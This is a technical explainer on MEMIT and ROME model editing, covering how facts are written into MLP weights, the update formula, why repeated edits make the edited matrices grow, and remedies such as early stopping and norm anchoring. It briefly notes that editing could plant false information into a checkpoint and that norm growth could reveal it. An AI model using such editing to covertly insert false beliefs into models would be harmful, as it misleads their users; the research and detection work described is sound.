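# Weight growth and spectral changes left by repeated and mass MEMIT edits

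## How MEMIT writes facts into a model's weights

MEMIT changes the facts that a language model states by directly calculating changes to a few of its weight matrices, without retraining. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a way to insert thousands of facts at once, for example to update an ageing model. Like other locate-then-edit methods, it picks fixed layers of the network and computes a change to one matrix in each.

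Gupta, Fang and colleagues found in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) that repeated editing makes the few matrices the editor updates grow, while the other weights stay the same. Meng and colleagues warned that a malicious actor might use their editing method to insert false or damaging information. Someone who downloads a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) that its publisher describes as an unmodified base model, meaning the model as pretraining left it, could therefore look for a few unusually large matrices as a sign of editing. How much this search can reveal depends on how the editor changes a matrix.

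### The matrix that the editor changes

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $h^l$ is the token's vector after layer $l$, $a^l$ is the output of the attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m^l$ is the output of the MLP block, a small network that processes each token by itself. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds remains part of the sum for the layers above it, which lets MEMIT split one desired change across several layers.

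The MLP block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

$$m^{l} = W k, \qquad k = \sigma\left(W_{in}\,\gamma(h^{l-1})\right)$$

The function $\gamma$ rescales the input, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. $W$ is the output projection, which brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. In GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used in many editing experiments, the stream has 1,600 dimensions and $k$ has 6,400 entries, so $W$ is a 1,600 by 6,400 matrix. Within a layer, locate-then-edit methods change only $W$. Llama models have three matrices in the MLP block instead of two, and the edited matrix is again the one that projects back into the stream.

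The choice of $W$ rests on the idea that it works as a store of keys and values. This idea draws heavily on the work of Geva, Schuster and colleagues, who argued in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that MLP blocks behave like a lookup table. Their annotators examined 160 neurons of a 16-layer model and found a recognizable pattern in the text that activated each one, such as phrases that end in a time range. In the upper layers, the vector that such a neuron contributes through the second matrix favored the actual next word far more often than expected by chance. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates this view in much the same form.

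In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT's predecessor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and treated $W$ as a linear associative memory. In this coarser view of the matrix, the complete vector $k$ that enters $W$ is one key, and the output $Wk$ is its value. Editing a fact means changing $W$ so that a given key returns a different value. Because $W$ has 6,400 columns, it can return exact, freely chosen values for at most 6,400 independent keys, and ordinary text produces vastly more keys than that. ROME and MEMIT therefore use least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors.

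### One fact, step by step

*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (Gupta, Preteepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the procedure with a false statement, "The capital of Malaysia is Singapore". The subject is Malaysia, the new object is Singapore, and the prompt is "The capital of Malaysia is".

The editor works at the last token of the subject, here the final piece of the word "Malaysia". To get the key, it first runs the model on several short texts that end in "Malaysia", each with a different random beginning. It records the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of each text and averages these vectors to reduce the effect of any one context. In the formulas of both the ROME and the MEMIT papers, these texts stop at the subject, so the key represents Malaysia in general. The value therefore has to supply the information that the edit concerns the capital.

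Next the editor computes the target value, the output that would make the model answer "Singapore". No weights change at this stage. MEMIT takes the subject token's vector at layer $L$, the last of the layers it is about to edit, and adds an adjustable vector $\delta$ to it. Gradient descent then tunes $\delta$ until the rest of the network, running as usual on the altered vector, gives "Singapore" a high probability:

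$$z = h^{L} + \arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} -\log \mathbb{P}_{\delta}\left[\,\text{Singapore} \mid x_j,\ \text{The capital of Malaysia is}\,\right]$$

The $x_j$ are $P$ random prefixes, and the subscript on $\mathbb{P}$ means that the model runs with $\delta$ added. The resulting $z$ is a target for the residual stream at layer $L$, and the target value for each edited matrix is derived from it. On GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, Meng and colleagues ran 25 steps of gradient descent and kept the length of $\delta$ below three quarters of the length of $h^L$, so a longer $h^L$ permits a longer $\delta$.

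ROME searches for the output of the MLP block directly. It also adds a penalty when the model's continuation of "Malaysia is a" drifts from the original, so that the model still identifies Malaysia as a country after the edit. The MEMIT settings in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) also include a weight for a drift penalty.

The weights change only in the last step, which doesn't use gradient descent. The new matrix comes from a closed-form solution, a formula that gives the answer in one calculation. The edit works in only one direction. If it makes the model answer "Singapore" when prompted for the capital of Malaysia, a separate edit would be needed to make the model answer "Malaysia" when asked which country Singapore is the capital of.

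### The update formula

Suppose the editor has a batch of $u$ facts, with keys $k_1, \dots, k_u$ and target values $v_1, \dots, v_u$. It looks for the matrix $\hat W$ that minimizes

$$\underbrace{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_k\left\|\hat W k - W k\right\|^2}_{\text{preservation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{u}\left\|\hat W k_i - v_i\right\|^2}_{\text{memorization}}$$

The names of the two terms come from Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*. Preservation penalizes any change in what the matrix returns for keys from ordinary text. Memorization penalizes any gap between what it returns for the edited keys and the target values. Writing $\Delta = \hat W - W$ for the change and setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta(\lambda C + KK^T) = RK^T$, and hence

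$$\Delta = R K^{T}\left(\lambda C + K K^{T}\right)^{-1}$$

The symbols stand for the following:

- $K$ holds the $u$ edited keys as its columns. In GPT2-XL it has 6,400 rows.
- $R = V - WK$ is the residual, where $V$ holds the target values as columns. Each column of $R$ is the gap between the value that the fact needs and the value that the current matrix returns.
- $C = \mathbb{E}[kk^T]$ is the average of $kk^T$ over keys from ordinary text, a square matrix that records which directions in key space the model uses heavily. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text.
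- $\lambda$ is a number, set by hand, that fixes how much preservation counts against memorization. A typical value is 15,000.
- The superscript $T$ transposes a matrix, and $-1$ inverts it.

The original derivation assumes that pretraining has already made $W$ the least-squares solution for all the old facts, then adds the new facts to the same sum and solves again. The version with an explicit preservation term gives the same formula but does not require this assumption.

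Multiplying by the inverse matrix shrinks the parts of a key that lie along directions ordinary text uses heavily, and leaves more of the parts along rarely used directions. This concentrates the update where it disturbs other outputs least. The update's rank (the number of independent directions in it) cannot exceed $u$. A single fact gives an update of rank one, and a batch of 100 facts gives one of rank 100 at most, while the matrix's maximum possible rank is 1,600.

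In tests on GPT-J, raising $\lambda$ kept unrelated facts and fluency closer to the original model's but made the edits less reliable. The best overall balance was at a $\lambda$ near 10,000.

ROME solves a stricter problem. It edits one fact in one layer and demands that the new matrix return the target value exactly, $\hat W k = v$, while disturbing other outputs as little as possible. For comparison, here is ROME's update beside what the MEMIT formula becomes when the batch holds a single fact:

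$$\Delta_{\text{ROME}} = \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^T C^{-1}}{k^T C^{-1} k}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^T C^{-1}}{\lambda + k^T C^{-1} k}$$

MEMIT's update differs from ROME's only by the $\lambda$ in the denominator. ROME closes the whole gap between the old value and the target, while MEMIT closes a fraction $s/(\lambda + s)$ of it, where $s = k^T C^{-1} k$. The average of $s$ over ordinary keys equals the number of entries in a key, which is 6,400 in GPT2-XL, so a $\lambda$ in the thousands is similar in size to a typical $s$. A key that points in an unusual direction has a larger $s$, so MEMIT closes more of the gap for it.

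In practice, the softer constraint reduces performance only slightly. Gupta and colleagues restricted both methods to a single layer and made 1,000 single edits with each, using a stabilized version of ROME. On GPT-J, both methods scored 92.34 out of 100 overall. On Llama-2-7B, 91.7 percent of MEMIT's edits carried over to rephrased prompts, compared with 96.7 percent of ROME's. Meng and colleagues had seen a similar gap at small numbers of edits and attributed it to ROME's hard constraint. In return, the softer constraint gives MEMIT a formula that accepts many facts at once.

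### Spreading the change over several layers

MEMIT does not place the whole change in one matrix. It works through its layers from the lowest to the highest, and at layer $l$ it sets the residual for each fact to

$$r^{l} = \frac{z - h^{L}}{L - l + 1}$$

where $z$ is the target for the residual stream and $h^L$ is the stream's current state at the last edited layer. The target value for the matrix at layer $l$ is then $Wk + r^l$, its present output plus this share. After updating one layer the algorithm runs the model again, because a change low in the network alters everything above it, and measures afresh how much of the gap remains. Each layer has its own keys and its own $C$.

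MEMIT edits five layers in Llama-3-8B. It assigns the lowest layer one fifth of the gap, the next a quarter of what is left, then a third, then half, and the highest all that remains. If every layer closed its full share, the five shares would be equal. The least-squares solution usually falls short, however, and the shortfall adds to the shares of the layers above. If each layer closed only half of its share, and ignoring side effects on the layers in between, the lowest layer's share would be 0.20 of the original gap and the highest layer's would be 0.49. This arithmetic alone is a reason to expect unequal changes across the edited layers.

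Meng and colleagues spread the edits across layers because earlier work had linked smaller parameter changes to more robust models. In their ablations, editing a wider range of layers improved all the main scores. Gupta and colleagues found that the benefit depended on batch size. Editing one layer was enough for batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT2-XL and 4,096 in GPT-J, and spreading the edits helped with larger batches. In Llama-2-7B, editing one layer worked for only 256 facts, but spreading the edits did not help in that model.

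### Which layers

The choice of layers is based on causal tracing, an experiment in the ROME paper. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's tokens to lower the probability of the correct answer, then restored one internal vector at a time to its clean state and measured how much of that probability returned. In GPT2-XL, restoring the vector at the last subject token around layer 15 recovered an average of 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost. MLP outputs at that token had a much larger effect than attention outputs (6.6 points against 1.6 at the peak). The MEMIT paper repeated the experiment on GPT-J and selected the range of layers where the MLP blocks mattered most.

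| Model | Layers in the model | Layers MEMIT edits (counted from 0) | Position in the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 48 | 13–17 | 29–38% |
| GPT-J | 28 | 3–8 | 14–32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 4–8 | 16–28% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 44 | 6–10 | 16–25% |

ROME uses layer 17 in GPT2-XL and layer 5 in GPT-J. All these layers lie in the early to middle part of the network. The five matrices that MEMIT edits in GPT2-XL hold only about 51 million of the model's 1.5 billion parameters.

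The layer lists are settings that a user can change. Some teams choose layers by trying out edits across the whole stack instead of by causal tracing. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* used MEMIT on a LLaMA model at layers 5 to 10 with $\lambda$ at 4,000. The formula doesn't require staying near the usual range, but there is reason to do so, since Meng and colleagues found that edits in late layers of GPT-J worked considerably worse.

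### How researchers score the edits

Two datasets recur in nearly all the experiments. CounterFact, released with the ROME paper, contains 21,919 records, each with a false statement to write into the model in place of a true one. zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is a set of questions with true answers.

On CounterFact, the efficacy score is the percentage of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score is the same percentage for rewordings of the prompt. The neighborhood score is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, where the true answer still has a higher probability than the new object. Many papers also report the harmonic mean of the three as an overall score, and generation entropy, which falls when a model repeats itself.

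Each CounterFact score compares only two candidate answers, so a model that outputs noise can still score about 50. On zsRE, the correct answer must be the model's top prediction, so a broken model scores near zero. The zsRE counterpart to CounterFact's neighborhood score is specificity, which measures accuracy on unrelated questions. Unedited GPT-J gets only 27 percent of these questions right, so low specificity is not in itself a sign of damage.

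### How to measure a matrix

None of these scores describes the weights. For that, researchers use a few standard quantities, which a matrix of four numbers is enough to show:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of a matrix. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which here is $\sqrt{9 + 0 + 16 + 25} = \sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$. The norm ratio is the Frobenius norm of an edited matrix divided by its norm before any edit.

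Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions whose outputs are also perpendicular, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs along those directions. The singular values of $A$ are about 6.71 and 2.24, because it turns $(1, 1)$ into $(3, 9)$, which is about 6.71 times as long, and $(1, -1)$ into $(3, -1)$, which is about 2.24 times as long. Their squares, 45 and 5, add up to 50, the square of the Frobenius norm. The squared singular values of any matrix add up to its squared Frobenius norm. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which is 3 for $A$. A matrix with a high condition number amplifies some inputs far more than others.

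Now add an update of rank one, the kind that a single edit makes:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Frobenius norm rises from 7.07 to 11.40, a norm ratio of 1.61. The larger singular value goes from 6.71 to 11.18 while the smaller stays at 2.24, so the condition number rises from 3 to 5. The matrix already amplified the input direction $(1, 1)$ the most, and now does so by a wider margin. In a large matrix, the few directions with the largest singular values span the dominant singular subspace.

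Subtracting the same update from $A$ has the opposite effect. The norm falls to 3.16 and both singular values become 2.24, so the condition number is 1. Whether an edit enlarges or shrinks a matrix depends on how the update aligns with the matrix's existing weights.

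## Why repeated edits enlarge the edited matrix

The effect of alignment on the norm follows from an exact formula. For any matrix $W$ and any update $\Delta$,

$$\|W+\Delta\|^2 = \|W\|^2 + \|\Delta\|^2 + 2\langle W,\Delta\rangle$$

where $\langle W,\Delta\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. For the matrix $A$ above, the squared norm is 50, the update's is 20, and the sum of products is 30. Adding the update gives $50 + 20 + 60 = 130$, and subtracting it gives $50 + 20 - 60 = 10$. The sum of products can never exceed $\|W\|\,\|\Delta\|$ in size, which gives the triangle inequality:

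$$\big|\,\|W\| - \|\Delta\|\,\big| \;\le\; \|W+\Delta\| \;\le\; \|W\| + \|\Delta\|$$

Gupta and colleagues found that the edited matrices grew with every editor they tried. They made 2,000 sequential edits to GPT2-XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, a related method called PMET, and MEND, which trains a separate network to predict weight changes. Ordinary training had the same effect in Llama-2-7B, whose attention and MLP matrices grew during continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of Python code and again during fine-tuning on 110,000 programming questions.

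Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, tracked the norm through 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B and reported that it rose throughout. Each of their updates wrote 100 facts, which averages out differences between facts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, instead made 10,000 updates of one fact each and saw the norm oscillate strongly, especially in GPT-J. Single edits can therefore lower the norm, which leaves the question of why the increases outweigh the decreases.

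Part of the growth is due to chance. If an update had no relation to the existing weights, the sum of products would be zero on average, and each update would add about $\|\Delta\|^2$ to the squared norm. After $n$ updates of similar size, the norm would have grown roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. This could happen with any method that keeps adding to a matrix, including MEND and fine-tuning. But this kind of growth slows down over time, while growth under MEMIT speeds up, so explaining MEMIT's growth also requires looking at what a locate-then-edit update writes.

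### What one edit does to the squared norm

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*, worked out the change for a simplified edit. It is ROME's exact edit of one fact, with the identity matrix $I$ in place of $C$, as if ordinary text used all directions in key space equally. With $v_{old} = Wk$ for the present value and $v_{new}$ for the target, ROME's formula becomes

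$$\Delta = \frac{(v_{new} - v_{old})\,k^T}{|k|^2}$$

To see what this does to the norm, split $W$ into a part that the edit keeps and a part that it overwrites:

$$W = \underbrace{W\left(I - \frac{kk^T}{|k|^2}\right)}_{\text{kept}} + \underbrace{\frac{v_{old}\,k^T}{|k|^2}}_{\text{written}}$$

The kept part of the matrix maps the key $k$ to zero and produces the entire output for inputs perpendicular to $k$. The written part maps $k$ to $v_{old}$ and the perpendicular inputs to zero. Adding $\Delta$ leaves the kept part unchanged and replaces $v_{old}$ with $v_{new}$ in the written part.

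Every row of the kept part is perpendicular to $k$, and every row of the written part is a multiple of $k$. Matching rows are therefore perpendicular to each other, the sum of products of the two parts is zero, and their squared norms add up as in Pythagoras's theorem. The written part has squared norm $|v_{old}|^2/|k|^2$ before the edit and $|v_{new}|^2/|k|^2$ after it. The difference is the whole change:

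$$\|W'\|^2 = \|W\|^2 + \frac{|v_{new}|^2 - |v_{old}|^2}{|k|^2}$$

A small case shows the identity at work. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_{new} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix currently returns $v_{old} = (2, 0)$, its first column. The edit replaces that column and leaves the second one as it was:

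$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared norm goes from $4 + 1 = 5$ to $4 + 9 + 1 = 14$. The new value has squared length 13, the old value 4, and the key 1, so the identity also gives $5 + 13 - 4 = 14$.

The change in the squared norm depends only on the lengths of the old and target values, not their directions, so a large update can leave the norm unchanged. A target of $(1, 0)$ would have lowered the squared norm to 2. A target of $(0, 2)$, which is as long as the old value, would have left it at 5, even though the update's squared norm would have been 8.

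The identity also covers MEMIT's softer constraint. A single-fact MEMIT update closes only part of the gap to the target, about 0.30 of it at $\lambda = 15{,}000$ and a typical $s$ of 6,400. This is the same as an exact edit toward a nearer target, so the identity holds if $v_{new}$ is the value that the matrix returns after the edit. For a batch, the same split works if the rows of the kept part are perpendicular to all the keys. The contributions of the facts then add up if the keys are perpendicular to one another, and interact if they are not.

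The matrix grows, then, when new values are longer than the ones they replace. Writing the target as $v_{new} = v_{old} + \delta$ gives

$$|v_{new}|^2 - |v_{old}|^2 = |\delta|^2 + 2\,\delta \cdot v_{old}$$

Adding $\delta$ to $v_{old}$ changes its squared length by $|\delta|^2 + 2\,v_{old}\cdot\delta$. This change is negative only when $\delta$ points against $v_{old}$ strongly enough for the second term to outweigh the first, which is impossible if $\delta$ is more than twice as long as $v_{old}$. Unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the length normally increases unless erasing the old fact requires a $\delta$ that mostly cancels $v_{old}$. MEMIT's limit on the length of $\delta$ does little to prevent an increase, because it scales with the length of the residual stream vector, which can be much longer than the output of a single MLP block.

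### The feedback loop

Over a long series of edits, the outcome depends on how the lengths of the values change as the matrix grows. The old value is $Wk$, so a matrix that is twice as large in all directions returns old values twice as long. With keys of constant length, the identity allows several kinds of growth:

| Target value | What each edit adds to the squared norm | Growth of the norm over $n$ edits |
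|---|---|---|
| The same length at every edit | Less and less, as the old values approach that length | Levels off |
| Old value plus a $\delta$ of fixed length in an unrelated direction | A constant amount | As $\sqrt{n}$ |
| Old value plus a $\delta$ of fixed length in the same direction | An amount proportional to the norm | Linear |
| A length that rises with the matrix, and faster than the old value's | An amount proportional to the squared norm | Exponential |

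Liu and colleagues measured which of these applies. They paused a series of edits at several points in Llama-3 and GPT-J, sampled facts, and averaged the squared lengths of the old and new values. Both averages rose roughly along straight lines with the squared norm of the matrix:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|v_{new}|^2 \approx s_{new}\|W\|^2 + b_{new}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|v_{old}|^2 \approx s_{old}\|W\|^2 + b_{old}$$

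The slope was consistently steeper for the new values than for the old ones, $s_{new} > s_{old} > 0$, which puts the edits in the bottom row of the table. A larger matrix leads to longer target values, the gap to the old values widens, and writing the new values enlarges the matrix again.

The target values probably keep pace with the matrix because later layers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before using it, though the measurement does not establish this. If the edited layers have made the stream longer, a $\delta$ of the old size turns it by a smaller angle and has less effect on the answer, so gradient descent needs a longer $\delta$. MEMIT's limit on $\delta$ permits this because the limit rises with the stream's length. A fixed limit would have held the simplified update to linear growth at most.

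A finding by Gupta and colleagues fits this account less well. After 2,000 ROME edits to GPT2-XL, the model's residual stream vectors on Wikipedia text were shorter above the edited layer, and at layer 40 they were little more than half as long as before. However, these lengths are averages over ordinary text, not over the subject tokens where the editor computes its target values.

### From the loop to an exponential law

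To make a forecast from the two straight lines, Liu and colleagues also needed the length of the keys. They found that it varied little from edit to edit, so they replaced $1/|k|^2$ with its average $K$. One reason to expect stable keys is that the vector entering $W$ depends on the layers below and on the first matrix of the same MLP block, not on $W$ itself. The same text therefore always gives the same key if an editor changes only one layer, but if it changes five layers, the keys in the upper ones can shift.

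Let $x_n$ be the expected squared norm after $n$ edits. Putting the fitted lines into the identity gives

$$x_n \approx x_{n-1} + K\left[(s_{new} - s_{old})\,x_{n-1} + (b_{new} - b_{old})\right]$$

Two abbreviations make this easy to solve:

$$R = 1 + K(s_{new} - s_{old}), \qquad \alpha = \frac{b_{new} - b_{old}}{s_{new} - s_{old}}$$

The equation then becomes $x_n + \alpha \approx R\,(x_{n-1} + \alpha)$, so each edit multiplies the same quantity by $R$. After $n$ edits,

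$$x_n \approx R^n x_0 + \alpha\,(R^n - 1)$$

Since $s_{new}$ is larger than $s_{old}$, $R$ is above 1. The growth is then exponential if $x_0 + \alpha$ is positive, that is, if new values are longer than old ones on average when editing begins.

Even an $R$ only slightly above 1 produces large growth over many edits. If, for illustration, each edit adds 0.2 percent to the squared norm, so that $R = 1.002$ and $\alpha = 0$, the squared norm doubles every 347 edits and the norm ratio reaches 10 after about 2,300.

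As a check, Liu and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the norm ratio against the number of edits. Exponential growth should give a straight line on this plot, at least when $\alpha$ is small compared with $x_0$ or the growth is well under way. Straight lines closely fitted the curves for both Llama-3 and GPT-J.

Liu and colleagues say they formally prove that common update rules can cause exponential growth, but the proof depends partly on measurements. The identity is algebraic and holds for every edit of the simplified kind. The constant key length and the two straight lines summarize measurements on particular models over a limited range of norms. The exponential law follows from the identity and these summaries. The mathematics does not guarantee that $s_{new}$ exceeds $s_{old}$ in another model or with another editor, and extending the law past the measured range assumes that the lines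 stay straight.

A theorem in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* seems at first to contradict exponential growth. It concerns MEMIT applied again and again in its standard form, one fact at a time. If the gap between target value and present value never exceeds some constant $c$, the norm after $t$ edits satisfies

$$\|W_t\| \le \|W_0\| + \frac{c}{2\sqrt{\mu}}\,t$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\lambda C$, the least factor by which that matrix stretches any vector. The proof shows that no single update can have a norm above $c/(2\sqrt{\mu})$, and the triangle inequality does the rest. This is a linear ceiling.

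The two results make different assumptions about the gap. If the gap can grow with the matrix, up to $g\|W\|$ for some constant $g$, the same argument allows each edit to multiply the norm by up to $1 + g/(2\sqrt{\mu})$, so the upper bound grows exponentially with the number of edits. The paper notes that its constants can scale with the weights and that explosive growth shortly before collapse therefore does not contradict its result.

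The paper's experiments include a variant of MEMIT that adds the keys of all earlier edits to the preservation term. Under the constant-gap assumption, the edited matrix's norm can grow only logarithmically, but it grew dramatically around 6,000 edits. So the gap or the length of the keys can't have stayed within a modest fixed limit.

If the loop is real, long target values should do more harm when they come early, because every later edit then starts from a larger matrix. In a relevant experiment, Liu and colleagues sorted 4,000 CounterFact edits by the size of what MEMIT would write for each on the original model. After 300 edits, MEMIT's overall score was 85.9 in the dataset's own order, 84.9 with the smallest writes first, and 51.5, about what a broken model gets, with the largest first.

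The large writes did the damage through their length. When the team rescaled every target value to one fixed length, a remedy they call norm anchoring, the three orders scored within 0.4 points of one another, all above 90. The score could also have dropped because the facts that need the largest writes are harder to edit, but the same facts in the same order did not lower it at this stage once the length was fixed.

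### When ordinary text uses some directions more than others

Liu and colleagues show that, with the measured $C$ that ROME and MEMIT use, the norm identity holds for $\|WC^{1/2}\|^2$ rather than $\|W\|^2$. Here $C^{1/2}$ is the matrix whose square is $C$.

This weighted norm has a simple meaning. Because $C$ is the average of $xx^T$ over the keys $x$ of ordinary text, $\|WC^{1/2}\|^2$ equals $\mathbb{E}_x|Wx|^2$, the average squared length of what the matrix returns for ordinary text. The general identity is therefore a statement about outputs:

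$$\mathbb{E}_x|W'x|^2 = \mathbb{E}_x|Wx|^2 + \frac{|v_{new}|^2 - |v_{old}|^2}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

The denominator is the quantity $s$ from the update formula, so one edit with a typical key in GPT2-XL adds only 1/6,400 of the difference in squared length to the average output, but thousands of such edits add up to a large change.

The plain Frobenius norm, on which the norm ratio rests, is no longer tied to the lengths of the values. A second small example shows the difference. Keep $W = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, let ordinary text use the first direction more, with $C = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, and edit the key $k = (1, 1)$. The old value is $(2, 1)$. Take a target of the same length, $(1, 2)$. The exact update gives

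$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1.8 & -0.8 \\ 0.2 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weighted squared norm is 17 before and after, as the identity requires. The plain squared norm rises from 5 to 7.16. With a target of $(2, -1)$, which has the same length, it would have fallen to 4.52. When $C$ is not the identity matrix, an edit can enlarge the matrix without lengthening any value, because it can move weight into directions that contribute little to the weighted norm but fully to the plain norm.

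The weighted squared norm always lies between the plain squared norm times the smallest eigenvalue of $C$ and the plain squared norm times the largest. So if one norm grows exponentially without end, the other must grow at the same long-run rate. Over a few hundred edits, though, the two can behave quite differently, because the eigenvalues of $C$ may span a wide range.

Liu and colleagues repeated their measurements for the weighted version. As before, the weighted key length $\sqrt{k^T C^{-1} k}$ was stable, both kinds of value rose roughly linearly with the weighted squared norm, and the slope was steeper for new values. The exponential law for the weighted norm, like the earlier one, is a consequence of fits.

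### Why the target values come out large

The loop needs target values that are longer than the old ones from the outset, and the editor's search for them tends to produce long vectors. The loss, $-\log p$ for a new answer of probability $p$, keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1. Because a model computes probabilities from exponentials of scores, it approaches certainty only by widening the gap between the scores. In log odds, the step from 95 to 99.7 percent is as large as the step from 49 to 95 percent. The search therefore tends to keep lengthening $\delta$ well after the model starts giving the new answer.

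According to Gupta and colleagues, the usual editors stop the search after about 20 steps or once the loss falls below a threshold, and by then the target probability averages 95 to 100 percent. They also measured how confidently unedited models state facts from pretraining, and the average for Llama-3-8B was 0.49. They then edited 1,000 CounterFact facts one at a time. With MEMIT, the edited model's average probability for the new facts was 0.77 in the preprint and 0.79 in the published version.

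Their remedy, most-probable early stopping, ends gradient descent as soon as the new answer is the most probable next token for every prefixed prompt in the loss. The rule sets no minimum probability, and with tens of thousands of possible tokens, an answer can rank first with a probability well below one half. On Llama-3-8B, the rule lowered the average probability of MEMIT's edited facts to 0.41 and cut the time per edit from 8.7 to 3.3 seconds.

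The preprint gives the same comparison for three models and includes EMMET, a version of ROME that can write batches:

| Model | Facts from pretraining | MEMIT | MEMIT with early stopping | EMMET | EMMET with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

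As expected, EMMET's exact constraint carries nearly all the confidence reached in the search over to the edited model, while MEMIT's softer constraint loses some of it. Because of this loss, early stopping leaves MEMIT's edits less certain than natural facts, and much less certain on GPT2-XL. This makes the edits slightly less effective on that model. Gupta and colleagues found that after 10,000 edits to GPT2-XL, 92.2 percent of edits succeeded with early stopping and 94.0 percent without it, and the paraphrase score was 77.0 instead of 79.9. But on Llama-3-8B, where plain MEMIT had broken down by then, early stopping raised the overall score from 50.1 to 62.2.

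These figures measure probability, so it is an inference that less confident targets are also shorter vectors. The inference is reasonable because the search begins at $\delta = 0$ and early stopping ends it after fewer steps. Confidence alone is a poor guide to how many edits a model can withstand. Gupta and colleagues also tried LTI (learn to inference), an existing method that restrains the search with additional loss terms. It lowered the probability of edited facts on Llama-3-8B further, to 0.29, but the overall score after 10,000 edits was 50.7, hardly better than with plain MEMIT.

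Early stopping did not end the decline either. Llama-3-8B still lost general abilities after a few thousand edits, so Gupta and colleagues added an explicit limit on the norm and combined the two measures in an editor called ENCORE. The exponential law suggests why stopping the search early would only delay the growth. It reduces what each edit adds, which brings $R$ closer to 1, but $R$ stays above 1 as long as target values still grow faster than old ones. Halving $R - 1$ roughly doubles the number of edits needed to reach a given norm ratio.

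## One large batch compared with a series of updates

The exponential law describes a series of updates, each starting from the matrix the previous one left. MEMIT can also write all its facts in one update. In that case, it computes every target value on the unedited model before changing any weights, so no target depends on an earlier write. Writing 10,000 facts at once therefore leaves a different matrix from writing the same 10,000 in sequence, even with identical settings.

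### How the two calculations differ

For a large batch, MEMIT solves one least-squares problem covering all the facts, and where their keys overlap, the solution balances their targets. For a series, it solves a new problem for each update. In plain MEMIT, that problem includes the new keys and the statistics of ordinary text, but not the keys of earlier edits.

A matrix with a single row shows the effect. Start from $W = (0 \;\; 0)$, make exact edits with $C = I$, and write two facts whose keys overlap:

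$$k_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},\; v_1 = 1, \qquad k_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},\; v_2 = -1$$

The joint solution is $(1 \;\; {-2})$, which returns both targets. In a series, the first edit gives $(1 \;\; 0)$. This matrix returns 1 for $k_2$, so the second edit must lower that output by 2, and the smallest update that does so is $(-1 \;\; {-1})$. The result, $(0 \;\; {-1})$, gives the correct output for $k_2$ but returns 0 for $k_1$, so the second edit has erased the first fact.

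Some sequential editors guard against this by adding the keys of earlier edits, stored as the columns of a matrix $K_p$, to the inverse:

$$\Delta = R K^{T}\left(\lambda C + K_p K_p^{T} + K K^{T}\right)^{-1}$$

The new term comes from an extra penalty, $\|\Delta K_p\|^2$, in the least-squares problem. It discourages any change in what the matrix returns for subjects edited earlier. In the example, a strict version of the penalty rules out any change to the first entry, so the second update becomes $(0 \;\; {-2})$ and the series ends at $(1 \;\; {-2})$, like the batch. In general, if the targets are fixed in advance and only one layer changes, a series with the extra term ends at exactly the same matrix as a single batch, however the facts are divided up. Statisticians call this procedure recursive least squares.

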